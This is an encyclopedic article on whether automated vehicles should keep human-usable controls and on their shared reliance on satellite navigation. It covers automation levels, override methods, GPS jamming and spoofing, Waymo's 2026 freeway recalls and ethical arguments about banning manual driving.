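# Human override of automated vehicles and the loss of satellite navigation

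## Automated vehicles, human override and satellite navigation

Automated vehicles are cars, trucks, aircraft, drones, ships, trains and farm machines that steer and set their own speed for all or part of a journey. They raise two questions that people usually discuss separately. The first is whether a person should keep the power to take over or stop the vehicle. The second is whether large numbers of these vehicles could fail at once because they all rely on the same satellites, above all the American Global Positioning System (GPS), to determine their position. The questions are connected because a person who can take over is one possible backup when a shared signal is lost. If the people on board cannot drive, or the vehicle has no steering wheel, it needs another way to continue or stop safely.

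Driverless cars are still few. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that China and the United States had about 8,000 robotaxis (taxis with no driver) in 2025, and cites an International Energy Agency forecast of up to three million by 2035. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global safety rules for fully self-driving vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the rules as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the forum also amended roughly 90 older regulations so that they apply to vehicles without traditional driver controls. Manufacturers therefore now face a practical choice about whether a car should have a steering wheel and pedals.

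### Levels of automation

The usual scale of driving automation for road vehicles runs from 0 to 5 and comes from SAE International's automotive engineering standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 0 the driver does everything. A Level 1 feature either steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 feature does both, but the driver must watch the road throughout. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, says that anyone who is expected to pay attention is still driving. From Level 3 upward, an automated driving system (ADS), meaning hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within set conditions, drives while it is switched on. A Level 3 car needs a driver ready because the ADS may request that a person take over, and it need only keep driving for several seconds after the request. A Level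 4 car needs nobody ready because it deals with its own failures, but it drives itself only within its set conditions, such as one city or one type of road, while a Level 5 car has no such limits.

The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, so "Level 4" on a brochure describes the intended design, not a test result. The scale covers only road vehicles. SAE International excludes anything that runs solely on rails, and aircraft and ships follow other schemes, although the question of who must be ready to take over arises for them too.

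### The minimal risk condition

When an automated car cannot continue its trip, it should reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash. At Level 3 the person who takes over decides whether to stop or drive on, while at Level 4 the ADS has to reach the stop by itself. The car can stop in its current path or, in an example from SAE International, switch on its hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder, park and summon help. If the failure disables the ADS itself, for instance through the loss of both main and backup power, at best a separate vehicle function will brake the car to a halt wherever it is.

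The UN rules of 2026 use the name "mitigated risk condition". They also ask more of cars that depend on a standby driver than the SAE definition of Level 3 does. As AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains, the system must check that the person is ready before it transfers control, and if nobody responds the vehicle must bring itself to a controlled state. (AUTOCRYPT sells vehicle security software.)

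Neither name guarantees that the vehicle will stop in a good place. SAE raised this point in the UN discussions in April 2026. Its paper, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), noted that the rules do not oblige a manufacturer to report a vehicle that reached the required condition but stopped somewhere unsafe. A poor stopping place may matter little for one car in a quiet street. But if a few hundred cars stop in their lanes within the same minute, they may together block the road for ambulances, even though each has reduced its own risk of a crash.

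### Kinds of human override

Human override here means any way for a person to replace, stop or redirect an automated vehicle's decisions. Arguments about override often go wrong because one side means a steering wheel and the other means a stop button. There are at least six kinds of override, listed below from the most control over a vehicle's movement to the least.

Driving by hand gives a person on board the most control. It requires manual controls (a steering wheel and pedals, or their equivalents) and someone in the driver's seat who can use them. Transferring control to that person while the vehicle is moving is called a takeover. A Level 3 car has to give up control as soon as the standby driver requests it, but a Level 4 car may delay. SAE International gives two examples. A car in a tight bend hands over gradually as the driver starts to steer, and a car in a fast convoy with small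 gaps leaves the convoy first, because a person may not be able to drive safely that close to the car in front. A car with full manual controls may therefore not respond to them at once. The controls are also no use in an empty vehicle, or to a passenger who is asleep or never learned to drive.

In remote driving, a person elsewhere, usually an employee of the company that runs the fleet, controls the steering and brakes and can overrule the automated driving system (ADS). SAE International describes a remote driver bringing a campus delivery vehicle back to its yard after it has parked itself because of a fault. Remote driving needs a working radio link, and the link must be fast because the images are already out of date when they reach the driver. Each remote driver can also drive only one vehicle at a time, so a company with a hundred vehicles per remote driver cannot rescue them all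 at once.

In remote assistance, distant staff provide information a vehicle requests or suggest a path, while the ADS does all the driving. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops in front of an object that seems too large to drive over, and an assistant looks through its cameras, sees an empty bag and tells it to proceed. In another, the assistant draws a new path around unexpected roadworks. Assistants can get a stuck vehicle moving again, but they cannot brake for a child who runs into the road. They also step in only when something prompts them, usually a request from the vehicle, so they may never help a vehicle that makes an error without any sign of it.

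A passenger needs no driving skill to use a stop button or an emergency lever like those on trains. Either one makes the vehicle try to reach a minimal risk condition, such as being stopped on the shoulder, or halt in its path if there is no better place. The passenger can make the vehicle stop but has little control over where. These controls also cannot move a vehicle that has already stopped on a level crossing.

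Police officers and firefighters may need to switch off the automation at a fire or crash so that the vehicle does not drive into hoses or set off while somebody is leaning into it. They can do this only at the vehicle itself, one vehicle at a time, and a car without manual controls may then have to wait for a tow truck. An officer can also direct a vehicle without disabling it. A British proposal for guidance on the UN rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have an automated driving system (ADS) respond to police instructions to pull over or avoid a road, either through remote staff or by letting the officer drive. Loudspeaker announcements give an officer even less control. Under SAE International's definitions, an officer who announces that vehicles should ignore a stop sign is not driving them, and the announcement is only part of the scene, which the ADS may or may not take into account.

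The last of the six methods is an official order that closes an area to automated vehicles, such as a flooded district, a harbour or a block of airspace. A transport authority, port or air traffic service issues the order, and the companies that run the vehicles carry it out by changing where their vehicles may go. The order does not steer vehicles and cannot free one that is already stuck inside the area, but it is the only method that reaches a whole fleet in one step. The steering wheel, first on the list, gives the finest control but reaches only one vehicle. This trade-off between control and reach matters when a satellite signal is lost, because the loss affects many vehicles together.

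### How satellites give position and time

GPS is one of four global navigation satellite systems (GNSS). The others are Galileo (European Union), GLONASS (Russia) and BeiDou (China), and many receivers use several together. GNSS gives a vehicle its absolute position on the globe. Inside GNSS's *Towards Navigation Safety for Autonomous Cars* explains that cameras, radar, laser scanners and motion sensors instead measure recent movement, or position relative to a stored map. The article also emphasizes that buildings and trees block or distort satellite signals, so a car needs those other sensors too. An aircraft at cruising height has a much clearer view of the sky.

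Each satellite carries atomic clocks and continually broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver calculates how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. That distance places the receiver somewhere on a sphere centred on the satellite. The spheres from two satellites cross in a circle, and a third sphere cuts that circle at two points, one of which can normally be ruled out because it is far out in space. Three satellites would therefore be enough if all the clocks were perfect.

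But the receiver's clock is a cheap one and always somewhat wrong. That single error shifts every measured distance by the same amount, so the receiver treats it as one more unknown. For each satellite *i* it has an equation:

measured distanceᵢ = √[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²] + c·b

Here x, y and z are the receiver's coordinates, those with the subscript are the satellite's, c is the speed of light and b is the error of the receiver's clock. The receiver needs signals from at least four satellites because there are four unknowns (x, y, z and b). Additional satellites help it average out errors and detect a signal that is inconsistent with the others.

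Satellite navigation requires extremely precise timing. Light travels 299,792,458 metres per second, so an error of one microsecond (a millionth of a second) in the timing of one satellite's signal makes the measured distance to that satellite wrong by about 300 metres. Inside GNSS reports that decades of work brought the permitted vertical error for landing aircraft down to 10 metres, and that a car needs a limit about ten times tighter to stay in its lane. That limit is about one metre, which corresponds to a timing error of roughly three billionths of a second.

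The signals are also very weak when they arrive. A GPS satellite transmits with some tens of watts, comparable to a household light bulb, from about 20,200 kilometres up, and its beam has to cover the whole visible face of the Earth. A small antenna on the ground collects around 10⁻¹⁶ watts, less than the electrical noise in the receiver. The receiver can detect the signal only by searching for a known pattern. Received radio power falls with the square of distance, so a transmitter one kilometre away, about 20,000 times closer than the satellite, produces a signal some 400 million times stronger for the same transmitted power. A low-power device on the ground can therefore overwhelm the satellite's signal.

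Solving for b also gives the receiver the time to well within a microsecond, so telephone and data networks use GNSS receivers as clocks. In many mobile networks, neighbouring masts must be synchronised to within a few microseconds, or their transmissions interfere with one another. Networks often have backup clocks that stay accurate for a while after the satellite signals are lost, a period engineers call holdover. If holdover ends before the signals return, the fault that left a vehicle without its position may also cut the link to its remote driver.

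### Jamming, spoofing and common-cause failure

Jamming drowns satellite signals in radio noise, so the receiver cannot calculate its position. In a familiar case, a van driver plugs a small illegal jammer into the dashboard to hide from his employer's tracking system, and also jams the receivers in nearby cars.

Spoofing means sending false satellite signals so that a receiver reports the wrong position or time. For example, the map on a pedestrian's phone may show her at an airport on the edge of town when she is in the city centre. For a vehicle, spoofing can be worse than jamming, because a jammed receiver reports that it has no position, so the ADS can turn to its other sensors, call for help or stop. A spoofed receiver may keep reporting a plausible position, in which case a person waiting for a request to take over never gets one.

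In *Shared Authority Concerns in Automated Driving Applications*, Cummings and Ryan imagined an attacker who spoofs GPS across a large city at rush hour and forces cars off bridges or into buildings. They were writing about Google's early prototypes, which, by their description, used GPS to place the car on a stored map and set the route, and used cameras and laser scanners to track where it was on the road. A false GPS position would therefore be more likely to send such a car down the wrong street than off a bridge, unless its software gave the map priority over sensor data.

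A common-cause failure is the failure of many units through one shared cause. A second GPS receiver protects a car if the first one breaks, but not against a jammer, which can block both. The International Transport Forum's *Safer Roads with Automated Vehicles?* (2018) applied similar reasoning to communication links and recommended that crash avoidance never depend on shared outside channels alone. Human backups should also be checked against failures that affect many vehicles at once. A driver in each car can respond however many cars lose their signal, provided that the driver is fit to take over. Ten remote operators may be enough when faults occur one at a time, but far too few when every vehicle in the city requests help in the same minute.

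## The case for keeping controls that a person can use

People who want automated vehicles to keep a steering wheel and pedals usually accept that the software drives well most of the time. They think somebody on board should still be able to drive when it does not, or when that person would rather drive. Four separate arguments support this view, and an objection that defeats one may not affect the others.

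### Situations that the designers did not foresee

In *Hands Off*, her testimony to a US Senate committee, Mary Cummings (2016) supported a Californian ruling that required a person in the driver's seat. She attached an article in which she and Jason Ryan called vehicle automation "inherently brittle" because it can account only for the factors its programmers included.

The case for keeping usable controls is that software will eventually mishandle a situation that its design did not cover. A person on board will often understand that situation, since people know why somebody puts out cones or parks a police car across a lane. To act on that understanding in a moving car, the person needs a steering wheel and a brake pedal.

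The part about programmers has dated somewhat. Companies now train much of their driving software on examples, so it can cope with many scenes for which nobody wrote a rule. Training leaves gaps too, however. In 2016 Cummings listed standing water and a police officer's gestures among the things that self-driving cars handled badly. Ten years later Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, issued recalls over both. (A recall of this sort is usually a software update, and the cars never visit a garage.)

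Waymo's record on freeways in 2026 is the best recent evidence for keeping controls that a person can use. The company began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed its procedures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off lanes under construction. Waymo described all thirteen events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. It attributed the May events to software that put too much weight on avoiding other freeway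 hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

Elliot Slade was riding in one of the Bay Area cars with his fiancée. In The Washington Times (2026), he described the car "freaking out" as the lanes merged. He told CBS News that he could see construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up. He thought they were both going to die. Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential neighbourhood.

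Slade understood the scene when the software did not, which is consistent with the argument. In Phoenix, a wheel would probably have helped anyone in the driver's seat who was watching, because a driver can see a ramp closure sign before reaching the ramp. In the Bay Area, a passenger would have had only a moment to stop the car from passing between the cones. Slade could more easily have cut the episode short by slowing the car once it was inside the closure, though a frightened person suddenly taking over at speed would have been a risk. Waymo did not state in its filing how many of the thirteen cars had anyone in them.

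These cars did have steering wheels, because Waymo's fifth-generation vehicles are converted Jaguars with ordinary controls. The company tells riders to stay out of the driver's seat, so the dispute over robotaxis like these is about who may use the wheel as well as whether the car has one.

Waymo filed a recall on 6 May because its cars, on faster roads, might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. The case behind NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) involved a car with nobody inside, so a steering wheel would have made no difference.

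On 8 June, Waymo decided on the construction-zone recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles. According to NHTSA's report, the new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also enabled its remote assistants to do more for a car that had entered a zone. Waymo began to return to the freeways on 25 June.

Waymo's cars continued to have closed-lane incidents after the fix. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), citing later recall documents, reports eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Two events drew the attention of the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. On 6 November, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol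 vehicles that were running a traffic break, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap in the traffic where crews can clear debris or a crash. Hogan had never heard of the manoeuvre when he first encountered one, but he slowed down and stayed back anyway. Almost anyone awake at the wheel on 6 November would have done the same, so a passenger with working controls could have prevented that event. A watchful driver would probably have kept out of the Burlingame closure as well. If the cars were empty, a steering wheel would have prevented neither incident.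 The recall documents give too little detail to judge the other incidents of October and November.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any Californian freeway, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction would last until Waymo showed that it had corrected the faults. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in every other market the same day, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). It continued testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Defenders of manual controls can fairly argue that Waymo relies on a person in the driver's seat while it doubts its software on freeways. But that person is an employee whose job is to watch the road, while a passenger may not be paying attention to it.

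Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering what appears to be its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no final remedy for that problem by 30 November, when Rivers wrote, and was keeping its cars off freeways. The other concerned junctions where an officer directs traffic by hand. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, in The Straits Times, reports that this recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would probably have stayed put, since people know that an officer they cannot see for a moment is still there.

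Waymo replies that nobody was hurt in the freeway events, which it called "largely isolated incidents", and that no car hit anything. In a statement to Engadget, reported in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, it described the November recalls as standard steps in refining its technology. It also claims 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Both sides may be right about the facts. WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, who thinks that automated vehicles are safer than human drivers but often "can't understand context".

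The best objection to this first argument is that every favourable verdict above assumes an attentive passenger. Cummings and Ryan themselves note that automation bores people, bored people look for distraction, and drivers who rarely drive lose their skill. Even an attentive person takes about half a second to react. Somebody who has paid not to drive has little reason to watch the road, so the argument depends heavily on evidence about how well people take over.

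There is less reason now than there was in June to object that software learns from its mistakes across the whole fleet and should therefore close each gap after the first few incidents. The November incidents came after Waymo had already corrected the fault once. Similarly, The Straits Times reports that most of the cases in which Waymo cars illegally passed a stopped school bus happened after the company said it had installed the remedy.

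### Different weaknesses in people and software

Even if people drive no better than software, they may be a useful backup because they fail at different moments. One driver's tiredness does not affect drivers in other cars, while a software fault is present in every copy. Waymo estimated that all 3,871 recalled vehicles had the construction-zone defect, and seven of them made the same kind of mistake on one day. People can also still see the road when satellite navigation is jammed.

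The benefit of pairing a person with the software comes from a simple product:

P(both fail) = P(software fails) × P(person fails, given that the software has failed)

Suppose that the software mishandles one situation in 10,000. If the person would miss one in ten of those, both fail only once in 100,000 situations, a tenfold improvement. The person's error rate matters most here, and the relevant rate is the one at the moment the automation fails, perhaps after an hour with nothing to do, rather than the one during normal driving. If people then miss nine cases in ten, the backup removes only a tenth of the failures.

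Aviation gives the argument some support. Cummings and Ryan report that the accident rate of commercial jets fell from about 4 per million departures to 1.4 after automation began spreading through cockpits in the mid-1970s. Airlines kept their pilots throughout, which shows that trained people and automation can work well together, but not how much of the improvement came from the pilots.

The same article gives counterexamples. In 1972 the crew of Eastern Airlines Flight 401 were so absorbed in a faulty indicator light that they did not notice somebody had accidentally disengaged the autopilot, and the aircraft descended into the Everglades. In 2009 two Northwest pilots flying on autopilot were distracted by a conversation and flew about an hour past Minneapolis. Cummings and Ryan conclude that human and machine weaknesses interact. In the formula, automation raises the second factor.

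The formula also leaves out the risk that a person who can correct the software when it is wrong will overrule it when it is right. In an invented example, the software errs in 100 of a million situations, and the person corrects 50 of those errors. If the person also interferes harmfully in just one in 10,000 of the 999,900 situations the software handles correctly, that adds about 100 new errors, and the pair does worse than the software alone. The better the software becomes, the rarer harmful interference has to be for a steering wheel to reduce errors overall.

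This objection is strongest in everyday driving and weaker when one cause disables many vehicles. If jamming or a bad update stops a whole fleet, the software has already failed in every car, so a person who takes over is not overruling a correct decision. A manufacturer could therefore lock the controls during normal driving and release them only after the car has stopped. That would protect against very few of the freeway events of 2026, but it would let a capable passenger drive a stranded car off a junction.

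### Responsibility and control

Many people think it is unfair to hold someone responsible for what they could not control, and dangerous to let machines do harm for which nobody is responsible. They conclude that a human must keep control. This is usually called "meaningful human control", a phrase that came from the debate on autonomous weapons.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning in 2018, and their account does not require anyone to hold a steering wheel. It sets two conditions:

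- *Tracking.* The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. When those reasons or facts change, its behaviour should change with them.
- *Tracing.* One must be able to trace what the system does to at least one person in the chain of its design and use. That person has to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and also to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

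Slade, the road crew, the police and Waymo all had good reason to want the car he was riding in out of the roadworks. The car did not respond to those reasons, so the tracking condition failed. A working steering wheel would have let Slade make the car's movement follow his reasons. Software that recognised the cones would also have met the condition, without his help.

Slade does not satisfy the tracing condition, because he was a paying passenger with no training in the system and no way of knowing that it might steer into a closed lane. Waymo's staff come much closer to satisfying it, because the company's Field Safety Committee had been reviewing the Phoenix incursions since April and its Safety Board later decided on the recall. People who were nowhere near the car can therefore be responsible for the May events.

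Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023) note in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy* that the theory does not claim that drivers should remain in control, only that some human actors should. It supports manual controls only if we also assume that the person in the vehicle is the one who ought to answer for how it moves. That assumption is plausible for an owner who knows the car well and decides when to switch the automation on, but it is hard to defend for a passenger who has just hailed a taxi.

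A wheel could even make it harder to assign responsibility fairly. If Slade had grabbed one and hit a worker while swerving back, a court would have had to decide how much he was to blame, even though the software had put him there. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because he absorbs the blame for a system over which he had little real control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash. An advocate of manual controls can answer that the law could protect passengers who intervene in good faith. That would deal with the unfairness, but it would also give up the idea that the person with the wheel is responsible.

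### Choosing how to travel

The last argument is that deciding how to move through the world is part of running one's own life, so a vehicle that takes all those decisions away needs a justification even if it never crashes. An expert group appointed by the European Commission accepted a version of this argument in 2020, when it recommended that automated vehicles protect people's ability to decide about their movements.

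Santoni de Sio and Fossa find that "autonomy" has three meanings in that recommendation and the report around it. One is control over driving decisions, such as when to overtake, how fast to go and how much room to leave a cyclist. These are often moral choices, because they show a driver's care or disregard for others. They give the example of a speed limiter that the driver cannot override in an emergency. Autonomy in this sense is an argument for cars that share control with a driver.

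Autonomy can also mean the freedom to lead a good life, which requires getting about, and this meaning leads to the opposite conclusion. People who are blind or too frail to drive gain independence only from a car that does all the driving, and would be poor candidates for sharing control. Other passengers can use the travel time as they like only if they don't have to supervise the car. Fossa (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy*, calls this result paradoxical because these gains in autonomy depend on handing over all decisions about steering, speed and behaviour in traffic. He adds that partial automation can also support a driver's autonomy, for example by detecting fatigue.

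The third meaning is that people should have a political say in which transport systems their society builds. This supports letting the public decide whether vehicles keep manual controls, even if they decide against keeping them.

A rule that somebody must be ready to drive creates a sharper conflict between the first two meanings than a wheel that nobody has to use. A wheel adds some cost and takes up some space, but it doesn't make a blind passenger less independent. The argument from autonomy is therefore a reasonable case against forbidding manual controls in private cars, but a poor one for requiring a competent driver in every vehicle. It must also account for other people, such as cyclists and pedestrians, whom a driver's choices put at risk without their consent.

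In 2016 Brandon Schoettle and Michael Sivak of the University of Michigan surveyed about 600 licensed American drivers, and nearly all wanted a completely self-driving vehicle to have a steering wheel and pedals "or some other controls". The survey is ten years old, and hardly anybody had ridden in such a car at the time. Its wording also does not show whether a simpler device would have satisfied the drivers.

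In "No wheel but a dial" (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich asks who should decide how a self-driving car drives. He rejects the existing arguments for leaving the choice to passengers and those for imposing one mandatory setting, but draws from them a list of requirements that any good arrangement should meet. He then proposes a setting, designed to meet those requirements, that would let passengers influence how the car drives without steering it. Taxi passengers have always had roughly this much autonomy. They can ask the driver to slow down or avoid the motorway, and few mind that they cannot drive the car themselves.

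Santoni de Sio and Fossa are unsure whether such indirect control is enough. A preference set before the journey covers only the choices the designers thought to offer. Even if Slade had chosen the gentlest setting on the dial, the car could still have driven between the cones.

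## The case for removing manual controls

Anyone who drives endangers other people, including pedestrians, cyclists and the occupants of nearby cars. If software can make the same trip with less danger to them, driving by hand is hard to justify. This is the main argument for removing the steering wheel, and it does not depend on what the passenger prefers. A second argument is that drunk, frightened or malicious people will sometimes seize any control within reach.

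### Human drivers as "drunk robots"

The philosophers Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, set out the first argument in four steps:

1. People may have a right to risk their own lives, but their right to endanger others without consent is much weaker.
2. The public accepts the risks of driving only as far as they are needed for transport and convenience. Its support for laws against drink-driving shows that it resents anything beyond that.
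3. Once automated vehicles endanger others less than human drivers do, people can have the transport and the convenience without the extra risk.
4. A person who then takes the wheel imposes that extra risk needlessly. This is wrong, and the law will eventually forbid it.

The human driver at step 4 is the "drunk robot" of the title, because a sober person is impaired compared with the available software. If software cut crashes by three quarters, sober people would crash four times as often as the software, which is roughly the ratio American researchers have found between drivers at the 0.08 percent alcohol limit and sober drivers.

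The argument also limits what manufacturers may do. Sparrow and Howard think it is unethical to sell driverless vehicles until the vehicles are safer than human drivers, but they take no position on when that will be.

Step 2 is the easiest to dispute, since societies tolerate plenty of avoidable risk. Sparrow and Howard admit that governments decline to lower speed limits even though doing so would save lives. They also discuss speed limiters, which would prevent many deaths but which the public has never wanted to make compulsory. They reply that a limiter takes something away from the driver, while automation frees the driver from a chore, so people will have less sympathy for anyone who refuses automation. This prediction about public opinion fails for people who like driving, because they lose more from a ban on manual driving than from a speed limiter.

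Other writers have gone further in defending a ban. Verdict (2016), a legal commentary site, points out that few cars had turn signal lights before the 1940s, and that nobody would now defend selling a car without them, even though drivers could use hand signals. Julian Müller and Jan Gogoll, in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, also conclude that morality requires a ban, but they assume that automated cars have become significantly safer and would ban manual driving only from regular traffic. They then look for an arrangement that people who love driving could accept. Their threshold is easier to defend than Sparrow and Howard's, under which manual driving would be wrong even if automated cars were only one percent safer.

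Dakota Digital Academy's *When Safer Than Average Human Drivers* raises a different difficulty. It lists the availability of safer alternatives as only one of five things that bear on whether a risk is acceptable, along with informed consent, voluntary acceptance, the balance of benefits and harms, and a fair distribution of risks and advantages. It adds that a duty to use self-driving cars needs more support than a finding that they are permissible, because a duty makes every other choice wrong. The objection has some force against making people buy new cars, but less against Sparrow and Howard's central point, because a pedestrian has not consented to anyone's driving and a safer alternative makes the danger to her avoidable.

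Philosophers have usually assumed that driving is permissible. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* observes that most would reject a theory of risk if it forbade driving. But driving seemed permissible partly because people had no safer way to make many of their journeys. If they get one, the intuition will be weaker evidence that driving is permissible.

### Crash rates of robotaxis and human drivers

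Step 3 is a factual claim, and the evidence for it now comes mostly from Waymo. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, published a peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody in the driver's seat, through January 2025. The researchers counted crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, then compared Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in similar vehicles on similar roads in the same places.

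Waymo had lower rates than human drivers of crashes with a reported injury, crashes in which an airbag went off, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or death, and all three differences were larger than chance would explain. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions, where injury crashes were 96 percent less frequent than for human drivers (95 percent confidence interval 87 to 99 percent) and airbag crashes were 91 percent less frequent (76 to 98 percent). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent. Those results matter most to Sparrow and Howard's argument, which concerns danger to others.

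This study is much better evidence than a company's press statement, because outsiders can check the crash reports and the method. But Waymo supplied the mileage and employed the researchers. The figures for human drivers also depend on an estimate, since drivers don't report many minor crashes. The study doesn't cover Tesla or Zoox (Amazon's robotaxi company), which use different software.

The study also ends before Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways, where its cars later drove into closed lanes. A low injury rate on city streets doesn't show how safe the same software is beside a road crew at 65 miles an hour. More recent evidence is more limited. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that crashes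 per million miles were falling. That analysis compares Waymo only with its own past, not with human drivers.

Deaths are too rare for 56.7 million miles to reveal much about them. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, gives NHTSA's early estimate for 2025 as 36,640 road deaths in the United States, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. At that rate human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so a fleet could easily record none without being any safer. A standard rule of thumb is that if no event occurs in *n* miles, the true rate is below 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. To show a death rate below the national one, a fleet would therefore need

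n = 3 / (1.10 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 270 million miles

without a single death. Even that would be a rough comparison, because the national figure includes country roads and freeways.

Step 3 is therefore well supported for one company's cars on the city streets where they have driven most, but it is unproven for freeways and for other companies.

### Averages and rare events

An average can hide the conditions in which software does worst. In an invented example, software has one crash per million miles in ordinary conditions and human drivers have five. Rare conditions, such as a citywide loss of satellite signals, make up one mile in 100,000. In those miles the software crashes 1,000 times per million miles and human drivers 10 times. The overall rate for the software is

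0.99999 × 1 + 0.00001 × 1,000 ≈ 1.01 crashes per million miles

Human drivers still average almost exactly five. The software is about five times safer overall, but 100 times more dangerous in the rare conditions. If those conditions never occurred during the test period, the average would not reflect them.

Even with the rare miles included, the software in the example causes far fewer crashes than human drivers, so people who want to protect others should let it do the routine driving. But the average cannot show that a car needs no backup for the rare mile. The human rate of ten crashes per million miles also applies only to someone who is already driving and paying attention.

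Sparrow and Howard point out that a small share of drivers, many of them young or reckless, cause most fatal crashes, so software could be safer than the average driver and still be more dangerous than most drivers. A careful fifty-year-old woman who let the software drive might then face a slightly higher risk so that others could be safer. Philosophers who object to trading one person's safety for another's would want to wait until the software is safer than most drivers, or even the best. Sparrow and Howard expect the wait to be short and think governments should in any case minimise total deaths, as they do in public health.

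Sparrow and Howard do not consider a middle course, in which a law could first bar people with bad driving records from driving manually. This would capture much of the benefit while leaving careful drivers alone. However, it would give up another benefit they expect from a complete ban, because automated vehicles would still share the road with human drivers. Sparrow and Howard argue that human drivers are among the hardest things for automated vehicles to predict, and that people will learn to cut in front of cars that always give way.

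### From a ban on driving to a car without controls

Banning routine manual driving is different from banning steering wheels. Sparrow and Howard describe two laws that governments might pass, since people keep their cars for about a decade and an outright ban would be unpopular. One would require new vehicles to drive themselves and have no manual option. The other would prohibit manual driving on public roads in cars that can drive themselves. The second law would allow cars to keep their steering wheels, and a legislature could add an exception for emergencies.

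They condemn driving by hand because the software would do the same job with less danger to others. That reasoning supports an exception when the software has left a car stranded across a junction, because it then cannot do the job at all.

The same point affects liability. Sparrow and Howard expect an injured person one day to sue a driver who took over from a state-of-the-art automated system. They think the claim would probably succeed if the system was much less likely to crash than the driver, either in general or in the particular situation. Comparing them in the particular situation helps a driver who takes over because the system has plainly broken down, but comparing them in general could count against the same driver. A legislature that wanted an emergency exception would therefore have to write it clearly.

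Manufacturers could face claims as well. In product liability cases, courts in many American states consider whether a design's danger outweighs its usefulness, and Sparrow and Howard predict that an optional steering wheel will eventually fail this test. A wheel that unlocks only after the car has stopped would be more likely to pass, since it adds little danger at speed.

Sparrow and Howard expect cars without manual controls to be cheaper to build, insure and hire, so manual driving could dwindle while it is still legal. Removing the controls also allows different seating. Zoox's robotaxi has two rows of seats that face each other, which leaves no natural place for a driver. These are good commercial reasons to leave out the wheel, but they reflect the effects on the company and its customers, and if a stranded car holds up an ambulance, most of the harm falls on other people.

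### Misuse and the Germanwings crash

On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit during a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The co-pilot locked the door, set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet and ignored calls from air traffic controllers. The captain tried to break in, but about ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators concluded that the co-pilot had acted deliberately. He had a serious psychiatric illness that he had hidden from his employer.

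The crash shows that a person with final authority over a vehicle can misuse it disastrously, even after an airline has selected, trained and medically examined that person. A taxi company does none of this with its passengers. The crash also shows that protection against one misuse can enable another. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors against hijackers after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and on this flight the locked door stopped the one person who could have saved the aircraft from getting in.

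It is weaker evidence against steering wheels, however. The co-pilot gave the autopilot a fatal instruction and it carried the instruction out, so removing his control stick would have changed nothing. A limit on which altitudes the autopilot accepts over mountains might have stopped him, at least until he switched it off. An automated car without a steering wheel is still exposed to the equivalent danger, a harmful command to the software from a passenger, a hacker or an employee in the company's control room. The employee might reach many cars at once.

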